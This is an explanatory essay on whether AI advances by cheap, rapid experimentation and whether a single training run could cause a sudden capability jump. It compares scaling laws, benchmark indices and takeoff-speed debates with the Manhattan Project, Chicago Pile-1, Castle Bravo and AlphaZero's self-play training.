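# Does AI advance by rapid trial and error, and could one training run produce a sudden jump in capability?

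## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Modern artificial intelligence advances largely by experiment. Developers change how they train a model, run the training, test the result, and keep the change if the model improved. They do this in software, on chips they already have, whereas the makers of the first atomic bomb spent years building plants before they had enough material for one decisive test. Some people conclude from this contrast that AI could advance much faster than earlier technologies, perhaps in a single leap. Others answer that the experiments worth running are expensive and that the gains are gradual.

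In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) credits the idea of a leap in AI capability to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would therefore design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how long such a change would take. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, Hanson expected decades of accumulating inventions, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years.

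Good's argument needs neither cheap experiments nor one spectacular training run. Those ideas joined it later, and they are worth prising apart again.

### Four claims that do not follow from one another

The four claims are that AI experiments are cheap, that they are quick, that one training run could produce a model far more capable than the earlier trend would predict, and that AI progress could speed up further AI progress. None of these claims implies the next.

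An experiment can cost little and still be slow. Suppose a company trains a small model to propose drug molecules and judges it by what happens to cells in a dish. The computing may cost very little, but the company still has to wait for the cells to respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between AI agents working on AI software, which can test a change and observe the result rapidly, and progress in biology, which may depend on slower and noisier feedback from the physical world. Even a purely digital experiment has a minimum length. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the numbers produced by the last, so beyond some point extra chips don't shorten it.

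Rapid trial and error doesn't imply a sudden jump either. If a team tries a thousand ideas a month, and thirty of them each make training 1 percent more efficient, training becomes about a third more efficient every month without any single run producing a jump. Rapid testing may even make jumps rarer, because the team adopts each improvement as it finds it.

A sudden jump in capability also doesn't have to lead to self-reinforcing progress. A program that suddenly plays a board game better than anyone can't design its successor just because of that skill. Progress reinforces itself only if the improved system does the research that improves the next one, and does enough of it to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

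AI can also speed up its own development without a sudden jump in capability. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods alone, with the stock of chips fixed. They do so because developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. This definition allows for continuous growth. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continues for a year, the capability reaches about 310 times its starting level, compared with about three times at a steady 10 percent. Yet each month's gain would have taken less than two months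 at the previous month's growth rate. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast".

### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is one continuous process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model is given a passage of text, often from the internet, and predicts the next word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

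The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or writing code, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to success more likely. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in maths and coding to this kind of checkable feedback and to model-generated text. They add that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

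Developers make many small runs before they commit to a big one. An experiment is a run that tests whether an idea works. The ideas that work go into a recipe, and the final training run follows that recipe at full scale to produce the model a company releases. So there are at least two speeds of trial and error. A small experiment may take minutes or hours, while Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Ord gives a wider range, from seconds to revise the software wrapped around a finished model, to months to design better pre-training, to decades to develop a new generation of chip-making machinery.

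What connects the small runs to the large one is the scaling law. Compute means the quantity of computation, or the chips that supply it, and pre-training uses it roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text, therefore needs about a hundred times the compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how much error will remain, and a common form is

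$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that no amount of either removes. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to runs they have already made. If α is 0.3, ten times as many parameters halves the middle term. Another tenfold halves it again. The gains keep coming, but each one costs far more than the last.

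Developers can fit such a formula to cheap runs and use it to estimate what an expensive run should achieve. The claim that AI experiments are cheap depends heavily on how reliable these estimates are, because a cheap experiment is of little use if its result is misleading. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled. They say developers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but may learn little from them about which methods work at ever larger scales. The formula also predicts a model's average error at guessing text, which is different from predicting whether the model can repair a program or prove a theorem.

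### Putting capability on a scale

To say that a model jumped, one needs a scale for it to jump on. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) make poor scales, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top. A capabilities index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and fitted

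$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both tests.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a rescaled version up to date, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives its anchor points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A point on this scale has meaning only in comparison with familiar models or the usual rate of progress.

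That comparison gives a rough idea of how much size alone adds to capability. Ho and colleagues found that among models that share a recipe, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. On their scale, the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, and their central estimate implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress. A training run would need about 26 times the compute of its predecessor to gain a full year of progress from size alone. These estimates are rough because they rest on three families of Llama models with four models in each, and the separate families give six to ten months for the tenfold increase.

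The other common scale is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and times them, has the model try the same tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, reached about 50 minutes.

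A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50 percent on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set. The human timings are also noisy. One rough correction for this, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), would lower the best models'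 horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a jump well above the previous trend, and it is naturally measured in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a survey of past technologies, calculates how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the new gain, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year until then, and now stands at 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

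The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year, and a new model scores 20 points more than its predecessor, which came out six months earlier. Those 20 points would normally take 24 months but took six, so the jump is 18 months. AI Impacts recorded only discontinuities of at least ten years, so it would have left this one out, but 18 months is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

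Because of the subtraction, if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the method gives a discontinuity of zero.

The invented model might show no jump on a different metric. If time horizons had been doubling every six months and the new model's horizon is exactly twice its predecessor's, then it made six months of progress in six months on this metric. Both measurements can be correct, because they track different abilities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives a real example, the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858. It was an enormous leap for short messages, but it was so slow that anything over about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by ship.

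Changing the units alone causes little trouble when measuring progress. As Ord points out, progress in computer chess is roughly a straight line in Elo ratings and an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, but a given improvement represents the same number of years on either scale. Estimates can mislead when researchers assume a simple trend on a scale where progress doesn't follow one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If horizons double every seven months, as they did at first, either gain counts as about 23 months of progress. If a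 model made the easier gain in a single release, it would appear to jump 23 months ahead, but much of that jump would come from the choice of scale.

The choice of trend can matter as much as the choice of metric. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their index sped up around April 2024, from about 0.35 units a year to about 0.69. A model that gained 0.35 units in six months would be six months ahead of the older pace and almost exactly on the newer one. When they ran their detection method on artificial data containing no acceleration, however, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Grace's most extreme example is the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending upward.

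### Fast and slow takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Definitions vary. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries.

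In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff that doesn't require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely than not, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world.

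Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than today's growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing around 3 percent a year, while doubling in four years takes 19 percent. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning the test guarantees. Suppose AI can do any work a person can, and its output triples every year. Four years before it matches the output of all human workers, it produces about one eightieth as much as they do. Over those four years total output roughly doubles, and with some ordinary growth in human output, the takeoff passes Christiano's test. In the fifth year total output doubles again. The takeoff counts as slow, even though AI has gone from about 1 percent of the world economy to three quarters in five years.

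Yudkowsky objects that progress can be steady on the right scale and still have sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognisable, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky also doubts that output figures would give the warning Christiano expects, since regulators could keep useful but imperfect systems out of the economy for years while laboratory systems kept improving.

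## The atomic bomb: a costly programme, few full tests and a very large jump

In arguments about AI, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of both slow, expensive experimentation and a sudden jump. If one of the largest jumps on record came from a programme that could barely carry out a single full test, then jumps can't depend on rapid trial and error.

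### From fission to the first bombs

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists soon suspected that enough uranium, suitably arranged, would sustain this chain reaction.

Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago worked towards a self-sustaining chain reaction through small experiments. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, an extract from his memoir of the work, Fermi recalls that the physicists built and tested thirty "piles", stacks of graphite with uranium embedded in them, that were too small to sustain a reaction, before planning a full-sized one. They ran the full-sized pile on 2 December 1942, on a squash court under the stands of a university stadium, and it reached about half a watt. It held some 330 tonnes of graphite. In the technical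 report on it, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), Fermi wrote that obtaining enough graphite and uranium of the required purity was probably the greatest single difficulty.

A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, both much scarcer than ordinary uranium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of the natural metal and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium is made from uranium in reactors. The project built plants for uranium-235 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and for plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons.

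Los Alamos ended up with two designs. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which a shell of conventional explosive squeezed a plutonium core until it was dense enough to explode. The squeeze had to be almost perfectly even, and researchers could practise that part. They set off explosives around cores of ordinary metal, measured how the metal collapsed, changed the charges and tried again, losing only some explosive and metal when a test failed.

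Those rehearsals could not show whether a real core would explode, so the project detonated one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the test known as Trinity. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later used the gun design, which nobody had tested in full. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days after that, used the design that had worked at Trinity.

### What a full test cost

By the end of 1945 the programme had cost about $1.89 billion, or some $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, attributes about 80 percent of the spending to the plants that produced fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can explode) and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the focus of most accounts. Nearly three quarters of the total went on plant rather than operations,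 and Wellerstein suggests that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

Despite the programme's cost, the plants had produced very little fissile material by the summer of 1945. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructs the deliveries from declassified graphs. Los Alamos had received 2.6 kilograms of enriched uranium by early October 1944 and 64.3 kilograms by 17 July 1945. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms. A full test would have consumed the only uranium bomb, and Wellerstein estimates that there would not have been enough material for another until mid-September. Plutonium was slightly less scarce. Los Alamos had received about 16 kilograms of it by mid-July, and a core took about six, so the desert test used more than a third of the supply.

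So a physicist with a new idea about the shape of an explosive charge could try it cheaply, while one who wanted to test a second uranium bomb would have had to wait two months for the uranium. Bomb material soon became less scarce. By October 1945 Hanford was producing around 20 kilograms of plutonium a month, enough for three cores. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off 178 devices, almost one every two days, and *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (Olson, 2026) counts more than 2,000 tests in all. Full tests were rare in 1945 because the factories were new, but after the factories had been running for some years, nuclear weapons developers had plenty of trial and error too.

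AI chips resemble plutonium in that they come from enormous factories and are always in short supply. But a bomb test destroys its plutonium, while a chip can be used for the next experiment as soon as the last one ends. A company that finishes training a good model can also copy it in minutes onto as many suitable chips as it has. By contrast, Los Alamos had a proven bomb design in July 1945, but the United States had built only nine bombs by the end of the following summer's tests.

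### How a chain reaction crosses its threshold

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its neutron multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is 0.5, a thousand fissions lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, they lead to 2,000 and then 4,000. At exactly 1 the reaction sustains itself at a steady level, and the pile is "critical". Starting from $N_0$ fissions, the number after *n* generations is

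$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

With every control rod out, the Chicago pile had a *k* of about 1.0006, so a thousand fissions led to 1,000.6 in the next generation. At that rate, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, but after 10,000 generations it is about 400 times stronger. With a *k* of 0.9994, it would instead shrink to about one four-hundredth of its starting level over the same 10,000 generations.

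How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom at once, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them had done this, the pile's power would have doubled roughly every second. But about 0.65 percent come out later, some by many seconds, as the atom's fragments decay. The Chicago pile was so slightly above the threshold that it couldn't grow without these late neutrons, and the delay slowed its growth. Fermi reported that the power doubled about once a minute; other accounts give two minutes.

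That left time to push a rod back in. If *k* had risen by another 0.6 percent or so, there wouldn't have been time, because the immediate neutrons alone could have kept the growth going. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, emphasizes how narrow this margin was. A reactor isn't useful until *k* reaches 1, and it becomes uncontrollable when *k* is only slightly higher.

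Fermi could predict roughly when the pile would reach the threshold from measurements taken as it grew. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the number of neutrons in a pile below the threshold settles at a steady level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). This level is ten times the natural emission when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. As the physicists added layers, they left indium foil in the pile each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that reading. The result should fall to zero at the layer where the pile becomes critical.

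| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The middle column is alarming but not very informative on its own. The right-hand column falls fairly steadily. A straight line through its values at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53, and a line through its last two values reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical point.

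The theory behind the pile was good, though not perfect. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The earlier small piles had led the physicists to underestimate *k* slightly. They caught the error through their nightly measurements before it could do any harm.

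### Seven thousand years of progress at once

AI Impacts measured the improvement in explosives between 1944 and 1945, which is a different kind of jump from a pile crossing its threshold in an afternoon.

The survey of past technologies that Grace reported in 2020 covered 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in one jump. Besides the *Great Eastern* and the first Atlantic telegraph, they include the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. For explosives, the researchers compared how many kilograms of TNT it would take to match one kilogram of each. This figure had risen from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, and it was about 4,500 for the Nagasaki bomb.

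The jump was equal to roughly 5,500 years of progress at the old pace. Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings in a thousand years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gives about 7,000 years. The figure is still more than 3,000 years if the analysis assumes a linear trend or leaves out early gunpowder. Unlike the *Great Eastern*, the bomb remains a very large jump under any reasonable choice of trend.

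AI Impacts also looked at explosive power per dollar, and by this measure there was no clear progress. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it matched, counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the first nine bombs. The evidence is thin. The bomb's price comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his cargo cost, and the pilot guesses $25 million. The prices for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb.

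Explosive power per dollar is also a poor measure of what an air force wants to buy. One aircraft with one bomb could do what had previously taken a fleet. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares costs per person killed, and finds that the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing even when the cost of the whole project was included. By 1950, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper.

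AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost might change more smoothly than power per kilogram because people care a great deal about cost, so they look hard for improvements and can find many small ones. If this is right, a new AI model could improve suddenly on a test of ability while the cost of getting useful work from AI kept falling at its usual pace. The bomb only weakly supports this idea, though, because its costs are so uncertain.

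### How the survey chose its cases

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its count of ten events in 37 trends can't be read as the odds of one. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data, leaving around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. They say this skews the collection towards large jumps, and Grace treats the share of trends containing one, 32 percent, only as an upper limit for technology in general.

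A deeper objection to this sort of history is that anyone free to choose the technology, period and metric can find either a jump or a smooth curve. The bomb shows why people raise it, since it was a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram but perhaps no jump at all in explosive power per dollar. I think the objection is fair against claims about how often jumps happen.

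The complaint applies less to the size of this jump, because power per kilogram is an obvious measure for a weapon that has to be carried.

The survey also found that in fourteen of the fifteen trends whose pace changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Explosives followed this pattern. By 1960 the best bombs were about five million times as powerful as the same mass of TNT, over a thousand times better than in 1945. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, jumped by much. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

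### The pile as a model of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky used the Chicago pile as an example in his 2008 debate with Hanson. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes how Fermi had the last control rod drawn out in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, once at exactly the level Fermi had predicted. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing, and it kept doubling for 28 minutes.

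Yudkowsky concludes that a process can repeat the same small step and still change its behaviour abruptly. A foot of control rod made the difference between a *k* of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. Progress would peter out if each improvement an AI made to itself led on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, and would accelerate if it led to more than one.

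This fits poorly with Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology comes first. A slightly worse version did come first, but it was the same pile a few minutes earlier, and its output gave little reason to expect what came next. Christiano's argument also depends on the slightly worse version being nearly as useful, and a pile just below the threshold is useless as a source of power.

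Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because neutrons do the same thing every time, while a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new, so nobody should expect smooth growth at a rate they can calculate. Readers of the essay also objected that Fermi had a tested theory that predicted which layer would make the pile critical, and Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI. One reader thought the story made a threshold plausible but didn't show that one was near.

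In the pile, the bricks and rods set the multiplication factor, *k*, and the neutrons have almost no effect on it. In AI research, the systems doing the improving are also the ones being improved, so progress could change the equivalent factor. It might rise as better systems take over more of the research, or fall as the easy ideas run out, and the comparison with the pile doesn't show which will happen.

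Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that nuclear weapons were a huge leap because explosives switched from chemical energy to nuclear energy, which is vastly more concentrated, with no source of intermediate density. The leap didn't come from the chain-reaction threshold, since older explosives relied on chain reactions too. Grace therefore objects to the common inference that AI will probably leap because nuclear weapons did and somebody has likened AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the change of energy source.

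Grace argues that progress would have been abrupt even without the threshold that ruled out weak nuclear bombs. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first explosion. If weaker bombs had filled the gap and grown steadily stronger throughout those years, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

Grace's argument refutes the inference from the bomb to AI, but it does not affect Yudkowsky's argument about the pile, which concerns how a single system behaves and does not rely on the history of explosives. Yudkowsky's argument does, however, lack a measurement of AI's multiplication factor. A new training method could also turn out to be AI's equivalent of a new energy source. Physicists could calculate from the masses of uranium and its fragments that fission would release millions of times more energy than the same mass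 of TNT, but nobody has a similar calculation for an undiscovered training method.

### Why the first bomb already worked so well

The first atomic bombs destroyed cities, whereas the first version of an important invention is usually close to useless. The first Atlantic telegraph, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month, and the first laser had little practical value.

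One explanation for the jump is that the bomb's makers had little uranium and plutonium and were at war, so they had no reason to use a core on a crude demonstration. They solved the practical problems on paper and in rehearsals before they exploded anything. An objection is that a weak first bomb wasn't physically possible. Below a certain mass of fissile material there is no nuclear explosion, and above it even a crude, inefficient bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima produces an enormous one.

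But a crude bomb could have been powerful and still too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The laser's physical advantage over earlier lights was also immense, but the first laser did very little. Researchers could build a bad laser cheaply and improve it afterwards.

If this explanation is right, it is evidence against the idea that rapid trial and error makes a dramatic debut more likely. When attempts are cheap, everyone sees the bad early versions, but when each attempt is very expensive, developers have more reason to perfect the invention in advance, and the first attempt outsiders see may already be formidable. A large AI training run combines elements of both, since developers refine the recipe in small runs and then commit to one big one. However, the pattern is based on a handful of well-known inventions, many of which were noticed because they looked like possible jumps, and nobody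 has checked it against a fair sample.

### Castle Bravo: a test that far exceeded its forecast

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about five or six million tons of TNT, but the actual explosion was equal to about 15 million tons.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light atoms join together. Bravo's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the atom breaks up and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers counted on this reaction but treated the lithium-7 as inert, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives that mistake as the cause of the surprise. When hit by a fast enough neutron, lithium-7 also produces tritium and releases another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more usable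 fuel than its designers had allowed for, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the uranium around it.

Fermi's group in Chicago approached the threshold layer by layer and corrected their estimate as they went, whereas the designers of the Bravo test at Bikini went straight to conditions in which lithium-7, an ingredient they had assumed was inert, became active. Physicists could have found the mistake without a full-scale test by measuring in a laboratory how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons. But small experiments protect only against surprises that somebody thinks to test for, and nobody thought this reaction worth checking.

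Bravo's yield was much less surprising when compared with earlier bombs. In 1952 the United States had exploded Ivy Mike, a hydrogen device the size of a building, with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT. Bravo released two and a half to three times the energy its designers had predicted, but only about one and a half times as much as Mike.

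## AlphaZero: superhuman play from one run, and the argument drawn from it

In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. It began by placing stones at random, and three days later it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. In December a more general version, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), each in less than a day.

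People who expect AI to leap ahead after one successful run have often cited programs like AlphaZero, which played 44 million games of chess in training. Each game was a full test with a clear result. By comparison, the makers of the atomic bomb had enough material in 1945 for only two or three explosions.

### How the program learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. There are far too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all, so a strong program has to judge which moves to examine and who is ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that does both. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

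A search then checks these guesses by looking ahead. For each move it plays, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 short simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, *Q* is the average estimated result of those tries, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but remain unexplored. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations and the network gave some move a 10 percent chance. If the search hasn't tried the move yet, the bonus is *c*. After nine tries it has fallen to a tenth of that, and the move has to justify further attention by its results.

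By the end, the search has usually settled on better moves than the network first suggested. The training program uses this difference. It saves the share of simulations that went to each move, written π, and once the game is over it also knows the winner, *z*. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

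The first term is the error in the network's estimate of the result, *v*. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, **p**, match the search's preferences, and the third discourages very large parameters. The network therefore learns to predict, without searching, what the search would find. A better network then helps the next search look further along promising lines of play, which produces better training examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) point out in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improves the program only slightly.

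AlphaZero's self-play loop needs a perfect simulator and a result that no one can dispute. The rules of Go provide both, but a program learning to run a company or design a drug would have neither.

### What the runs achieved

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

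The paper also reports that learning progressed smoothly. Hourly tests would have shown steady improvement, but someone who tested the program only once a week would have seen it go from random moves to superhuman play.

AlphaZero used almost the same method with fewer features specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game, with nearly identical settings, and compared the results with leading programs (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

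| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) |
| Result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

For the nine-hour run, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games. The run was fast because self-play games don't depend on one another, so thousands of chips could play at the same time, together finishing about 1,400 games a second.

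### How far the programs departed from earlier trends

AlphaGo Zero was the fourth notable version of AlphaGo in two years. DeepMind rated them all on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Crazy Stone was one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo.

| Program | Known for | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Strong amateur play | about 1,900 |
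| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | Used no human games, October 2017 | 5,185 |

The biggest gap in the table, over 1,200 points, is between Crazy Stone and the first AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games. The next two versions each gained a little over 100 points a month. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is the smallest gap, though AlphaGo Zero still won their match by 89 games to 11. If Go had a discontinuity, it came in 2015, before anyone had trained a superhuman player from scratch. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also treats AlphaGo as a real break with earlier Go programs. The jump is harder to measure in years of progress, because the AlphaGo papers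 don't date the earlier ratings and some of the first AlphaGo's lead came from running on 176 graphics chips.

Master also complicates the idea of one decisive run. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. So DeepMind already had a slightly worse version of its final program that was beating every professional it played. DeepMind also used earlier runs to prepare for the final 40-day run. It tuned the search using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned it again using the network from the three-day run.

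Switching to a type of network borrowed from image recognition added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, and merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain equaled around five months of progress at the pace of the previous versions.

The effort behind Go programs had also grown. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two conditions under which a technology tends to jump. Either it can't work until every part is in place, or so few people are working on it that a small group can make several breakthroughs in a row. Go seems to fit the second. Crazy Stone was largely the work of one researcher, Rémi Coulom, while the AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors and the project used Google's chips. Companies now spend enormous sums on general AI, which leaves fewer neglected breakthroughs for a small group to make.

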